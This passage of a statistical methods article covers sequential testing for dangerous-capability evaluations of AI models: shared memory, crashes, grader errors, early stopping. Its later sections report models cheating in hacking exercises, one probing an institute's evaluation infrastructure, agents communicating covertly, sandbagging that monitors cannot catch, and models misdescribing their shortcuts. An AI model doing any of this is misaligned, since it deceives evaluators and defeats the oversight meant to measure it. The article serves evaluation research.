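Shared memory is a more serious problem. Suppose a model starting from scratch succeeds 1% of the time, but its first success leaves the solution in a folder that later runs can read, and they all succeed. There is a 61% chance that the first success comes by trial 94, which is early enough for the usual bet on 10% to raise a false alarm within 100 trials. Averaging linked runs doesn't fix this, because they succeed more often than isolated runs would, so the expected value of the average is too high.

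METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found in August that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved.

Shared memory typically shows up as a long streak of successes after the first one, or as a transcript in which the model uses a file or password it didn't find during that run. The evaluator can fix this by rebuilding the test environment from a clean copy before every run, and can check for shared memory by planting a harmless marker in one run and seeing whether the model can find it in the next. If real attackers would keep notes between attempts, the shared memory may be realistic, but then the whole series of attempts is one trial and needs its own threshold.

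Shared memory can also lower the success rate. For example, a practice system may lock an account after several failed logins and keep it locked for the next run. This could easily cause a false clearance, though it can't cause a false alarm.

### Changes during the test

A developer may update the model or its serving software during an evaluation without telling the evaluator. If the null hypothesis is that *every* version succeeds at most 2% of the time, the limit on false alarms still holds. However, a rejection might rest entirely on a new version that succeeds 10% of the time, and a report that attributed the result to the old version would be wrong. A claim of absence requires a separate 149 failures for each version, just as it does for each repaired scaffold.

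The best protection is an agreement with the developer to keep one version available throughout. An evaluator can also check for changes by rerunning a fixed set of tasks and comparing the results task by task, as Kübler and colleagues recommend. The comparison uses only the tasks whose result has flipped. If nothing has changed, each flip is like a fair coin toss, equally likely to go either way. In that case, if ten tasks flip, the probability that at least nine go from success to failure is 1.1%. With large benchmarks, this method detected drops in accuracy as small as 0.3%.

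The hacking tasks would make a poor check, because a model that fails 98% of the time produces very few flips. Tasks that it solves about half the time are much better. An evaluator who repeats the check every day should bet on the direction of the flips, with a threshold of 50%, instead of recalculating the p-value.

Test conditions can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though the company had not formally measured this. It suggests spreading runs over several times and days. To compare elicitation methods, the evaluator should also mix them within each session, or a method run at a quiet hour will look better than it is.

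The order of the tasks can have the same effect as drift. Suppose a model succeeds 4% of the time on the easier half of the tasks and never on the harder half, so its average is 2%. If the first 100 trials all use the easier half, the chance of a false alarm is 21%. If they all use the harder half, the 100 failures reduce the wealth to 0.0002, and it would then have to grow by a factor of 100,000 before the test could detect a real capability on the later tasks. In either case, a plot of results against trial number would show a trend. Choosing tasks at random removes the problem.

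An evaluator sometimes has good reason to favour certain tasks, perhaps because they take few resources to run or because the model has come close to solving them. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) shows how to correct for this uneven sampling when comparing two systems, and the same weighting works for a success rate. Before each trial, the evaluator sets the probability of drawing each task, using only past results. After the trial, they multiply the score by the task's intended probability and divide by the probability actually used.

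For example, the evaluator might give ten promising tasks half of the draws. Each of the ten now has a 5% chance of being drawn next, instead of 2%, so a success on it counts as 0.4. Each of the other 40 has a 1.25% chance, so a success counts as 1.6. The expected score is still the average success rate over all 50 tasks, and the usual bet remains fair. The reversed bet needs a slightly lower maximum stake, because a score can now exceed 1.

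### Late and missing results

A successful hacking run may finish in an hour, while a failing one continues until it reaches its token limit. Suppose the evaluator starts 100 runs at once, with a true success rate of 2%, and enters each result as it arrives. All the successes arrive before the failures. Two successes raise the wealth to 25, which is enough for a false alarm, and the chance of at least two is 60%. With 40 runs, the chance of a false alarm is still 19%.

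Results should enter the e-process in the order in which the runs started, but one slow run could then delay all the results behind it. If the stakes are fixed in advance, the evaluator can avoid the wait by counting every unfinished run as a failure until it finishes. Failure is the worst outcome for a bet on success, so the wealth calculated this way never exceeds the wealth calculated once all the runs have finished. If it reaches 20 at any point in the starting order, the evaluator can stop. For the reversed bets, the evaluator should count unfinished runs as successes.

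Crashed runs raise a similar difficulty, because runs that would have succeeded may not crash as often as runs that would have failed. In its infrastructure study, Anthropic ran the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processor limits. Infrastructure problems crashed 5.8% of runs under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. Most of the runs that crashed under the strictest limits would have failed anyway.

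Dropping crashed runs that would have failed removes failures from the record. If 5.8% of runs crash and all of them would have failed, a true success rate of 2% looks like 2.1%, which hardly matters. If half of all runs crash, the same 2% looks like 4%, and the chance of a false alarm within 100 recorded trials rises to 21%. Rerunning a crashed attempt until it finishes has much the same effect when only failing runs crash.

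Adding memory to prevent crashes can also change the scores. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut crashes to 2.1% without a clear change in scores. With still more resources, crashes fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the model could use approaches that needed more memory. The evaluator should therefore set the resource limits before the test and treat any later increase as a new elicitation method.

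A crash caused by the model's own memory use is best counted as a failure under the stated limits. If the cause clearly had nothing to do with the run, as in a power cut, the evaluator can repeat the same task. Drawing a new task instead would gradually remove crash-prone tasks from the test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues took a stricter approach: when one model did not respond to five requests on a problem, they dropped that problem for all 16 models. This changed no model's score by more than 0.72 percentage points.

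If nobody can tell why a run is missing, the cautious rule is to treat it like an unfinished run, counting it as a failure in the test for presence and as a success in the test for absence. Counting missing runs as successes makes absence harder to show. At a crash rate of 5.8%, 149 trials would include about nine crashes, and nine assumed successes would make it practically impossible to clear the method. Even at 0.5%, the chance of at least one crash in 149 trials is about even, so an evaluator who hopes to show absence should use a bet that still allows the test to do so after a success.

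## When measured success differs from real capability

The verdict about a model can be wrong even when the runs are independent and no results are missing, because an e-process tests the average score, which can differ from the model's capability. A grader may pass a failed run, or the model may find the answer in a file it shouldn't have read, or refuse a task it could have done.

### A grader that passes failures

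Suppose a model cannot do any of the tasks, but the grader wrongly passes 3% of its runs. The average score is then 3%, so a valid test against a 2% threshold should eventually reject. With a well-chosen bet, the growth rate is 0.00222 per trial and the alarm is expected after about 1,350 trials. With the usual bet on 10%, the wealth tends to shrink, but clusters of wrong passes still bring it to 20 within 100 trials in about 9% of evaluations.

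Graders rarely misjudge success on hacking exercises where the model must find a hidden string, because a program only has to compare the submitted string with the correct one. Mistakes are more likely when a person or another AI model has to judge the answer, as with a laboratory protocol.

If *f* is the share of failures that the grader passes, *s* the share of real successes that it passes, and *p* the real success rate, the average score is *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation to convert a threshold for the real rate into one for the score:

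p₀′ = *f* + (*s* − *f*)p₀

To test for presence, the evaluator needs only an upper bound on *f*, because setting *s* to 1 gives the highest score possible under the null. If *f* is at most 3%, the raised threshold is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.94%. Bets against this threshold are fair as long as the bound holds for every elicitation method. The table uses the same approximation as before for the number of trials, and assumes that *f* equals its upper bound and that the grader passes every real success.

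| Failures that the grader passes | Raised threshold | Trials to reach 20 at a real rate of 10% | Trials to reach 20 at a real rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 36 | 184 |
| 1% | 2.98% | 46 | 252 |
| 3% | 4.94% | 66 | 389 |
| 10% | 11.8% | 139 | 909 |

The test loses more power when the bound on the grader's false-positive rate is loose. If the evaluator assumes the grader could pass up to 3% of failed attempts but it never passes any, the test has no power against real success rates between 2% and 4.94%.

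To bound *f*, people can label a separate set of failed runs and count how many the grader passes. If it correctly fails all of 99 randomly chosen ones, the evaluator can be 95% confident that *f* is below 3%. But the chance that this bound is wrong counts toward the 5% limit. The evaluator could allow 1% for the bound, which requires 152 failed runs, all graded correctly, and 4% for the test, which must then reach a wealth of 25.

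Feng and colleagues instead estimate both of the grader's error rates from a small set of human-labelled runs and widen the margin to allow for the uncertainty. Their test has a fixed sample size, so it doesn't permit early stopping, and it relies on a normal approximation that they warn may be imprecise for rare events. Like a test for absence, it is designed to show that a rate is below a limit. They also work out when an AI grader is worth using. By their formula, if the threshold is 2% and the real rate is 0.5%, a grader that catches 90% of successes gives less power than the human-labelled runs alone, even if it never passes a failure. A random set of labelled runs contains too few successes to estimate the 90% well.

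In a test for absence, false passes only make it harder to clear a method, but real successes that the grader misses can lead an evaluator to clear one wrongly. If the grader catches 80% of real successes, a method at the 2% threshold can have an average score as low as 1.6%, which raises its chance of showing 149 straight failures from 5% to 9%. An evaluator who knows that *s*, the share of real successes the grader catches, is at least 80% can restore the 5% limit by betting against 1.6% instead of 2%. Clearing the method then takes 186 straight failures.

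### Confirming successes by hand

A single pass among many runs is weak evidence of capability when the grader is unreliable. Kaur calculates that if a procedure has a false-positive probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε. For one run with a 3% chance of a false pass, the odds increase by a factor of 33. But over 36 such runs, the chance of at least one false pass is 67%, so a report that "at least one run passed" multiplies the odds by at most 1.5.

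Passes are rare at these rates, so people can check all of them. The evaluator counts a run as a success only if the grader passes it and a person confirms it. If the person never confirms a false success, the average score can't exceed the real success rate, so the 2% threshold stays valid however bad the grader is. At a real rate of 10%, with a grader that passes 3% of failures, the test takes about 36 trials and produces four or five passes to check. Raising the threshold instead of checking by hand would take 66 trials. If the grader also misses a tenth of the real successes, the hand-checked test takes about 44 trials.

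The evaluator can count a pass as a failure until it is confirmed, as with an unfinished run. The person checking the pass shouldn't know the current wealth, since it is hard to judge a borderline run fairly when you know that one more success would end the test.

Confirmation also helps with absence, because 149 runs of an incapable model would otherwise produce four or five false passes. But it does nothing about missed successes, so someone has to look at the failures too. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, show how to do this with a random sample. A cheap grader scores every run, and a person checks each run with probability π. If the grader's score gives a multiplier of *e*(grader) and the person's score would give *e*(person), the wealth is multiplied by *e*(grader) for an unchecked run, and for a checked run by

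*e*(grader) + (*e*(person) − *e*(grader))/π

Averaged over the random choice of runs to check, this multiplier equals *e*(person), so the wealth remains an e-process even if the grader is inaccurate. The multiplier must also stay nonnegative, which requires π to be at least 1 − *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest multipliers in the original bet.

At the highest reversed stake, a success multiplies the wealth by zero, so *a* is zero and people have to check every run. To check only 20% of runs, the evaluator must reduce the stake to about 0.2. Clearing a method that never succeeds then takes 748 failures instead of 149, and people still check about 150 of them. Random checking therefore adds 599 runs here without saving any human work. Csillag and colleagues report savings that were often 100- to 1,000-fold in problems such as estimating diabetes prevalence, where cheap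 survey answers were plentiful. In a capability test, however, every cheap score still requires a run that may cost $10.

### More judges, similar mistakes

Evaluators sometimes ask several AI judges and take a vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much this helps, using nine models from seven families. The judges answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, which had each been answered by 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9% of the time. Across three such sets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been with independent votes.

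Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven models each judged ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A standard statistical model that treats the ratings as independent produced 95% intervals for the false-pass rate in 42 settings, and none of them contained the rate computed from human labels.

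Suppose two judges each pass 3% of failures, and the evaluator requires both to agree. If their errors were independent, only 0.09% of failures would get through. With the average correlation that Kohli measured, 0.39, 1.2% would. People also disagree on many of Kohli's questions, so judges may do better on clearer tasks. Even so, an evaluator should measure the false-pass rate of the whole panel instead of multiplying the individual rates.

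### Success by a forbidden route

Even a perfect string comparison doesn't show how the model got the string. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined this in hacking exercises with a defined scope and explicit rules. It defines cheating as any out-of-scope or rule-breaking action aimed at a shortcut, whether or not the model means to deceive. An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions and found that every model had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

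These are rates of *attempted* cheating, and they are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful shortcut that has inflated them. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

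In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the security company Dreadnode looked at successful cheating as well. They ran 22 models once on each of 23 public hacking challenges, with web search available, under three different instructions.

| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 33.0% | 210 | 132 |
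| Short ban on cheating | 18.6% | 204 | 174 |
| Detailed ban, with automatic failure for cheating | 8.5% | 185 | 174 |

The second row covers 21 models because one run was invalid. Without a ban, 37% of passes involved cheating. If shortcuts inflated scores by the same proportion in the running case, a model that succeeds honestly 1.5% of the time would appear to succeed 2.4% of the time. The challenges were public, so solutions were available. "Cheating" is a debatable word for the first row, since nobody had told those models not to look up solutions, but these passes are still poor evidence of hacking ability.

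A model that breaks into the scoring server has still broken into a server, and the evaluator should report this as a separate finding. It shouldn't count as a success on the original task, because the scoring server may be much easier or harder to enter than the target. Since criminals don't follow rules, it is more useful to judge a success by whether the same route would exist in a real attack than by whether the model followed the rules. Exploiting an unplanned weakness in the practice system can reasonably count, because the weakness may well have a real counterpart. Using a published solution or a file containing the answer usually shouldn't count, because a real attack would rarely offer either. The evaluator should write this criterion into the scoring rule before the first run.

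How cheating is scored can greatly change a capability estimate. METR (2026) estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but the interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

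Counting a shortcut as a failure is cautious when testing for the presence of a capability but unsafe when testing for its absence, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed without it. In the Dreadnode study, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 challenges cleanly when it had no instruction about cheating and 20 under the short ban on cheating. An evaluator who wants to claim absence should therefore count shortcuts as successes, or block the shortcut and start a new set of trials.

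Blocking shortcuts before the test is better still. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. These measures should also prevent many shortcuts. But AISI had provided internet access because real attackers have it, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it would be in use.

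Finding the remaining shortcuts takes work. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable; according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a search for suspicious commands and a human reviewer. If a test stops after three successes, a person can read all three transcripts.

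### Failures that hide an ability

Refusals and faulty tools only lower the score, so they matter mainly for claims of absence.

AISI found many such failures when it analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. One model did not engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, of about 800 messages each, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted the refusal as an answer, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted.

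Other models gave up more gradually. After a first attempt, they declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for the user to follow. Three models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the software was designed for a tool call in every message. Two others hardly used their reasoning mode, despite a "high" setting. A run ended when the model found the answer, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. Refusals and requests for help used some of those tokens. The newest model from each developer rarely gave up in these ways, but one of them triggered usage-policy warnings in 31% of its transcripts.

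If a model would succeed on 2% of attempts but refuses 30% of them at random, its measured rate is 1.4%, and the chance of 149 straight failures rises from 5% to 12%. More runs can offset random refusals, since the model would try the task in about 149 of 213 runs. If the model always refuses the same 30% of tasks, more runs don't help, because those tasks remain untested. Dropping the refused runs doesn't help either, because the hypothesis covers the full set of tasks.

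Whether a refusal is a fault depends on which kind of user the elicitation method represents. An ordinary customer will meet the same refusals, so they should count as failures in the success rate for plain prompting. Someone who steals the model can train the refusals away, so a test of that threat needs a version that doesn't refuse. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version as well as the final one. Evaluators can catch most of the other faults on development tasks by searching for refusal phrases, counting tool calls and reading some of the failed transcripts. They should also check the failures in the test itself before concluding that the model lacks the capability.

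### Holding back on purpose

A model may also fail deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This can cause a false clearance but not a false alarm, because a model can't do better than its best. If the model recognizes the test and deliberately fails, even a method that would otherwise reach the threshold has no chance of success, so the reversed bets are no longer fair.

More runs under the same method may add almost no evidence. Suppose one in ten capable models would hold back throughout a test. At least 10% of capable models would then clear the test, whether it had 149 runs or 149,000. Kaur argues more generally that if a single strategy governs all the runs, the total information from them can't exceed what that strategy lets through, however many results the evaluator collects. A model that holds back under all three methods clears all of them, so a different method helps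 only if it changes the strategy, as fine-tuning may do.

There is little evidence on how often models deliberately underperform (sandbag). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence that they had done so spontaneously. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals Apollo put in the model's instructions strongly affected its deceptive behaviour, so the result shows that sandbagging can happen but is weak evidence of how common it is in an ordinary evaluation.

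The small number of known sandbagging cases would be reassuring if evaluators could reliably detect sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without detection. Those results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the system card, as quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it" if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already doing so on safety-related tasks, though this is one insider's suspicion rather than a measurement. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help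 monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

Evaluators who claim that a model lacks a capability therefore need to state their assumption that it was trying to succeed, and give separate evidence for it. The 5% limit on false clearances accounts for bad luck in the runs but not for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

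## How much is saved, and how to check the procedure

Published tests of early stopping on AI evaluations report savings ranging from almost none to 97% of the planned work. Nearly all used ordinary benchmarks, where models succeed far more often than 2% of the time. None combined an e-process, several elicitation methods and adaptive allocation on a real dangerous-capability test, and neither did the SPRUCE simulations or the audits by Zhou, Vossler and colleagues. An evaluator who wants to use the whole procedure therefore has to estimate the saving by calculation and check the error rates on their own system.

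### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute's free tool optstop ends an evaluation when the estimated score is precise enough, which by default means that its *97% credible interval* is less than 5 percentage points wide. This is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Given the results and the starting assumptions, the true rate has a 97% probability of lying inside it. The tool also ends the evaluation if the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

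*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with three levels of performance. The three pass/fail settings used mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, on which the models scored about 5%, 50% and 83%. The other six used graded writing. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten runs each, or about 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 59–84% of the trials with pass/fail scores, 57–92% with grades from 0 to 10, and 93–97% with continuous scores. Scores at the stopping point differed from those of the full run by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

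These percentages depend on the size of the original plan. One of the continuous settings stopped after 142 trials, which is 93% less than 2,000 but only 65% less than 400. A fixed sample the same size as optstop's would also have given pass/fail scores within 1.7 points of the full run, but nobody would have known the right size beforehand.

The defaults are poorly suited to a capability test. An interval 5 percentage points wide can run from 0.5% to 5.5%, which leaves a 2% threshold undecided. The starting assumptions, which the evaluator can change, give a typical task only about a 0.5% chance of having a success rate below 2%. For numerical stability, the pass/fail model also keeps each task's rate at or above 0.25%, so it can't be used to check a rate against the 0.02% threshold that suits an attacker with 500 attempts.

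Optstop has a safeguard for rare successes. If the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which forces it to collect more data. None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately on artificial results with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, on the wrong side of a 2% threshold. With it, optstop stopped after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8%. However, that test applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. The default trigger of 1% would not have prevented the stop at 2.7%, so an evaluator with a 2% threshold should set the trigger well above 2%.

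Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, used planned looks instead of Bayesian intervals. They replayed the results of 206 models that answer questions about images, on a benchmark of 14,400 examples. Stopping when the 95% confidence interval narrowed to ±2.5 points used 20% of the examples, compared with about 30% for ±2 points and about half for ±1.5 points. The guarantee requires independent results, approximately normal averages and a number of looks fixed in advance. Their first look came after 600 examples, which is more trials than many capability tests can run. The normal approximation is also poor for small samples with rare successes.

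### Choosing which tasks to run

Early stopping can also save work by concentrating runs on the tasks that remain uncertain. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimated the number of tasks on which a model's success rate exceeds a chosen level. They treated each task as a bandit arm and always ran the one they expected to reduce the uncertainty most. This took 43–44% fewer runs than running every task equally often on two agent benchmarks, one with 15 household tasks in a text simulation and the other with 27 web-research questions. It saved little on 100 harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. It would also save little on hacking tasks if the model failed almost all of them.

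In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) used the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model would answer correctly. They simulated several kinds of model on sets of 500 questions and stopped when an anytime-valid interval was narrow enough. No rule for choosing questions was best throughout, and choosing uniformly at random was often competitive. Rules that concentrated on a few questions required smaller bets in betting tests, because a rarely chosen question gets a large weight when it does come up, and a large bet could then make the wealth negative. Predictions were less useful when the new model differed from the earlier ones.

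Drawing fewer separate conclusions can save more runs than choosing cleverly which runs to do. Hait simulated a comparison of two AI systems on four groups of tasks, with a 5% error limit that holds whenever the evaluator stops. The best design with a separate interval for each group took a median of 4,520 paired runs. Pooling the groups into one average took 965, or 765 when the evaluator sampled the noisier groups more often. Results were checked more often in the pooled designs, but this explains little of the difference, because the medians were still only 1,005 and 805 with checks every 100 runs.

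Among the designs that kept separate intervals, better allocation reduced the median from 9,180 to 7,980. Switching to intervals that adapt to the observed variability, again with the best allocation, reduced it to 4,520. For the running case, this suggests choosing good bets before refining the allocation rule, and asking for a separate verdict on each elicitation method only if the developer would act on those verdicts.

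### Stopping when a question is settled

A rough estimate is often enough for a decision. Arviv and colleagues also tried discarding any model as soon as its score was clearly below 60 points, while measuring the rest to within ±2 points. This rule eliminated 86 models early and reduced the total work from 50% of the full benchmark to 30%. This experiment is closer to a capability-threshold test than the others, though its cutoff is at a much higher success rate.

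Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, used e-processes to find the best five of 15 models. They compared models on the same question, so a hard question that lowered every score did not count against any one model. On six benchmarks, they needed 41–47% fewer questions than an earlier anytime-valid method. To decide only whether one particular model belonged in the top five, they needed 35–54% fewer. A version that skips models whose position is already clear reduced the total number of answers needed to find the full top five by 36–38%. They proved that the chance of a wrong result is at most 5%, and the error rates in their experiments stayed within that limit.

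Their simulations also show that the number of answers needed rises quickly as the gap at the cutoff narrows. Finding the top three of ten models took 716 answers on average when third and fourth place were 12 points apart, and 26,156 when they were 1.5 points apart.

In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), people judge which of two models gave the better answer. An e-process determines when a pair has had enough judgments, and a language model selects prompts likely to distinguish the two models. The method ranked all the models with about 7–22% of the total evaluation budget.

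### Why the percentages don't compare

| Study | What ends the test | Baseline | Error guarantee | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilditch | Interval is narrow or stable | 2,000 planned trials | None on false alarms | 57–97% |
| Arviv and colleagues | Interval reaches ±2.5 points | Full benchmark | 5% with planned looks | 80% |
| Kher and colleagues | Count of tasks above a set rate is precise | Equal runs per task | None on false alarms | 43–44% on agent tasks, little on refusals |
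| Hsu and Shekhar | Interval is narrow | Random choice of questions | 5% at any time | No consistent saving |
| Hait | Better system is clear | Separate intervals for four groups | 5% at any time | 79–83% |
| Kuang and Xia | Top five models are clear | Earlier anytime-valid method | 5% at any time | 41–47% |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Ranking is complete | Total evaluation budget | Set limit for each comparison | 78–93% |

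Estimating a success rate precisely and rejecting a hypothesis about it are different goals, and an evaluator may reach either one first. If a model succeeds on 20% of trials, an e-process rejects the 2% null after about 15 trials, when the estimate is still very rough. If the true rate is 2.1%, an evaluator may know it to within one percentage point long before they can show that it exceeds 2%.

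The amount saved depends just as much on the baseline. The next table compares the e-process with a plan that always runs 100 trials and with the fixed 69-trial test that ends at its fourth success. The table uses the earlier results for plain prompting, with a bet on 10% and a maximum of 100 trials.

| True rate | E-process: average trials | Compared with 100 trials | Compared with the fixed test |
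|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 2% fewer | 44% more |
| 5% | 80 | 20% fewer | 36% more |
| 10% | 40 | 60% fewer | 3% more |
| 20% | 15 | 85% fewer | 25% fewer |

The average saving therefore depends on which models an evaluator tests. If 5 of every 100 models have a success rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of 2%, the e-process uses only about 5% fewer trials than a plan of 100 trials. That evaluator would benefit mainly from being free to stop or continue testing.

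### What a Bayesian interval guarantees

Pilditch justifies stopping early by the *stopping rule principle*. In Bayesian statistics, conclusions depend only on the data and the *prior* (the evaluator's assumption about the rate before testing), not on why testing stopped. Kher and colleagues make a similar argument for choosing tasks adaptively.

Stopping once a Bayesian posterior probability passes a threshold does not limit false alarms for a model whose rate is exactly 2%. Suppose an evaluator tests plain prompting with the Jeffreys prior, a common default, and reports the capability as soon as there is a 95% probability that the rate exceeds 2%. One success in the first eight trials is enough to trigger a report, as are two in the first 29. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of a false alarm within 100 trials is about 26%, compared with 2.7% for the e-process.

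A Bayesian can reply that the problem is the prior. Before any trial, the Jeffreys prior gives a 91% probability that the rate exceeds 2%, and few people would believe that about a hacking test. If the prior correctly describes the models that come up for testing, at least 95% of the reports will be right, whatever rule the evaluator uses to decide when to stop.

A false-alarm limit doesn't guarantee that. Suppose again that five models in 100 succeed 10% of the time and the others 2%. With no limit on trials, an e-process that stops at 20 would detect all five and raise about 2.8 false alarms, so more than a third of its alarms would be wrong. A Bayesian who knew these proportions would wait until the likelihood ratio reached 361. At a 10% success rate, that takes about 70 trials, compared with 36 to reach 20.

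The disagreement is about whose assumptions the guarantee should rest on. Nobody knows what share of new models can break into networks, and developers, regulators and critics may each assume a different figure. An anytime-valid limit holds whichever figure they assume, so it is the better basis for a public claim. Bayesian estimates are useful for planning budgets and for judging how much to believe an alarm.

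The evaluator can also use a prior to choose the bets. Splitting the starting money equally among bets on 5%, 10% and 20% is the same calculation as a *Bayes factor*, the Bayesian measure of evidence, comparing an equally weighted mix of those three rates with a rate of exactly 2%. In this case, a poor prior slows the test but doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

Even by Bayesian standards, the reliability of a Bayesian interval depends on its statistical model. In simulations, optstop's nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time when tasks varied moderately in difficulty, and never when the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%. Pilditch therefore guarantees the width of the interval, not how often it contains the true value.

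### Checks to run before relying on the procedure

AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends first applying the tool to finished evaluations, then running it in the background of a full evaluation, and only then allowing it to stop one. The same order suits an e-process, with a simulation added as the first step.

In the simulation, the evaluator feeds invented results into the real software, including its allocation and stopping rules. The null must be true in every case, and the cases should include its edges, such as all three methods having a 2% success rate, or one having 2% and the other two zero. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, 10,000 simulated evaluations will usually measure it to within half a point. Plain prompting with a bet on 10% should give a false-alarm rate of 2.7% within 100 trials, so a very different figure points to a programming error. A small simulation can easily miss a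 faulty method. Hsu and Shekhar ran 16 repetitions in each setting of their main experiment, and a method whose intervals were right only 90% of the time would have a 19% chance of passing all 16.

Simulations include only the kinds of dependence that the programmer thought of. To look for others, the evaluator can replay the results of a finished evaluation in their original order and in 1,000 random orders. With a fixed bet on one method, the order affects the peak wealth but not the final wealth. If the original order gives a higher peak than 99% of the random ones, successes probably came in clusters or early in the test, perhaps because runs shared files or the tasks got harder.

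Replays also show how much the saving depends on order. Pilditch replayed each of the nine settings in 15 random orders, and for grades from 0 to 10 the saving rose from 57–92% to 96–97%. To replay an allocation rule, the evaluator needs plenty of recorded runs for every method, because the rule may assign more runs to one method than the original plan did.

Running the procedure in the background, or *shadow mode*, costs as much as a full evaluation. It can reveal practical faults, such as results entered in the wrong order or crashes that nobody scored. But it's a poor way to measure the false-alarm rate, because even if every model tested were below the threshold, it would take 59 evaluations without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

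Evaluators can test the grader and the environment by running a model known to lack the capability. The simplest way to be certain that the model cannot solve the tasks is to make them impossible, for example by removing the hidden string from a practice system. Any pass is then a grading error or a shortcut. If 149 runs produce no pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such runs would pass.

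The evaluator can check that the procedure detects a capability by planting one. This can be done with a password-locked model, which performs well only if the prompt contains the password, and software that supplies the password in a random 10% of runs. If the unlocked model always succeeds and the locked one always fails, the success rate is 10%. When one elicitation method is tested alone at that rate, the test should raise an alarm within 100 trials in about 18 of 20 evaluations, and 14 or fewer would clearly indicate a fault. Supplying the password in 2% of runs checks the test for absence, which should clear the method at most 5% of the time. Supplying it only when the method is fine-tuning shows whether the allocation rule drops a good method too early.

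These tests use a known success rate, so they don't show whether the elicitation methods could uncover a hidden ability. To test this, the evaluator can withhold the password and see whether fine-tuning brings out the ability. Success would be encouraging, but a planted ability may be easier to recover than one a model acquired in ordinary training.

### What to fix in advance and what to record

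| Part of the test | Fix before the first run | May change during the test |
|---|---|---|
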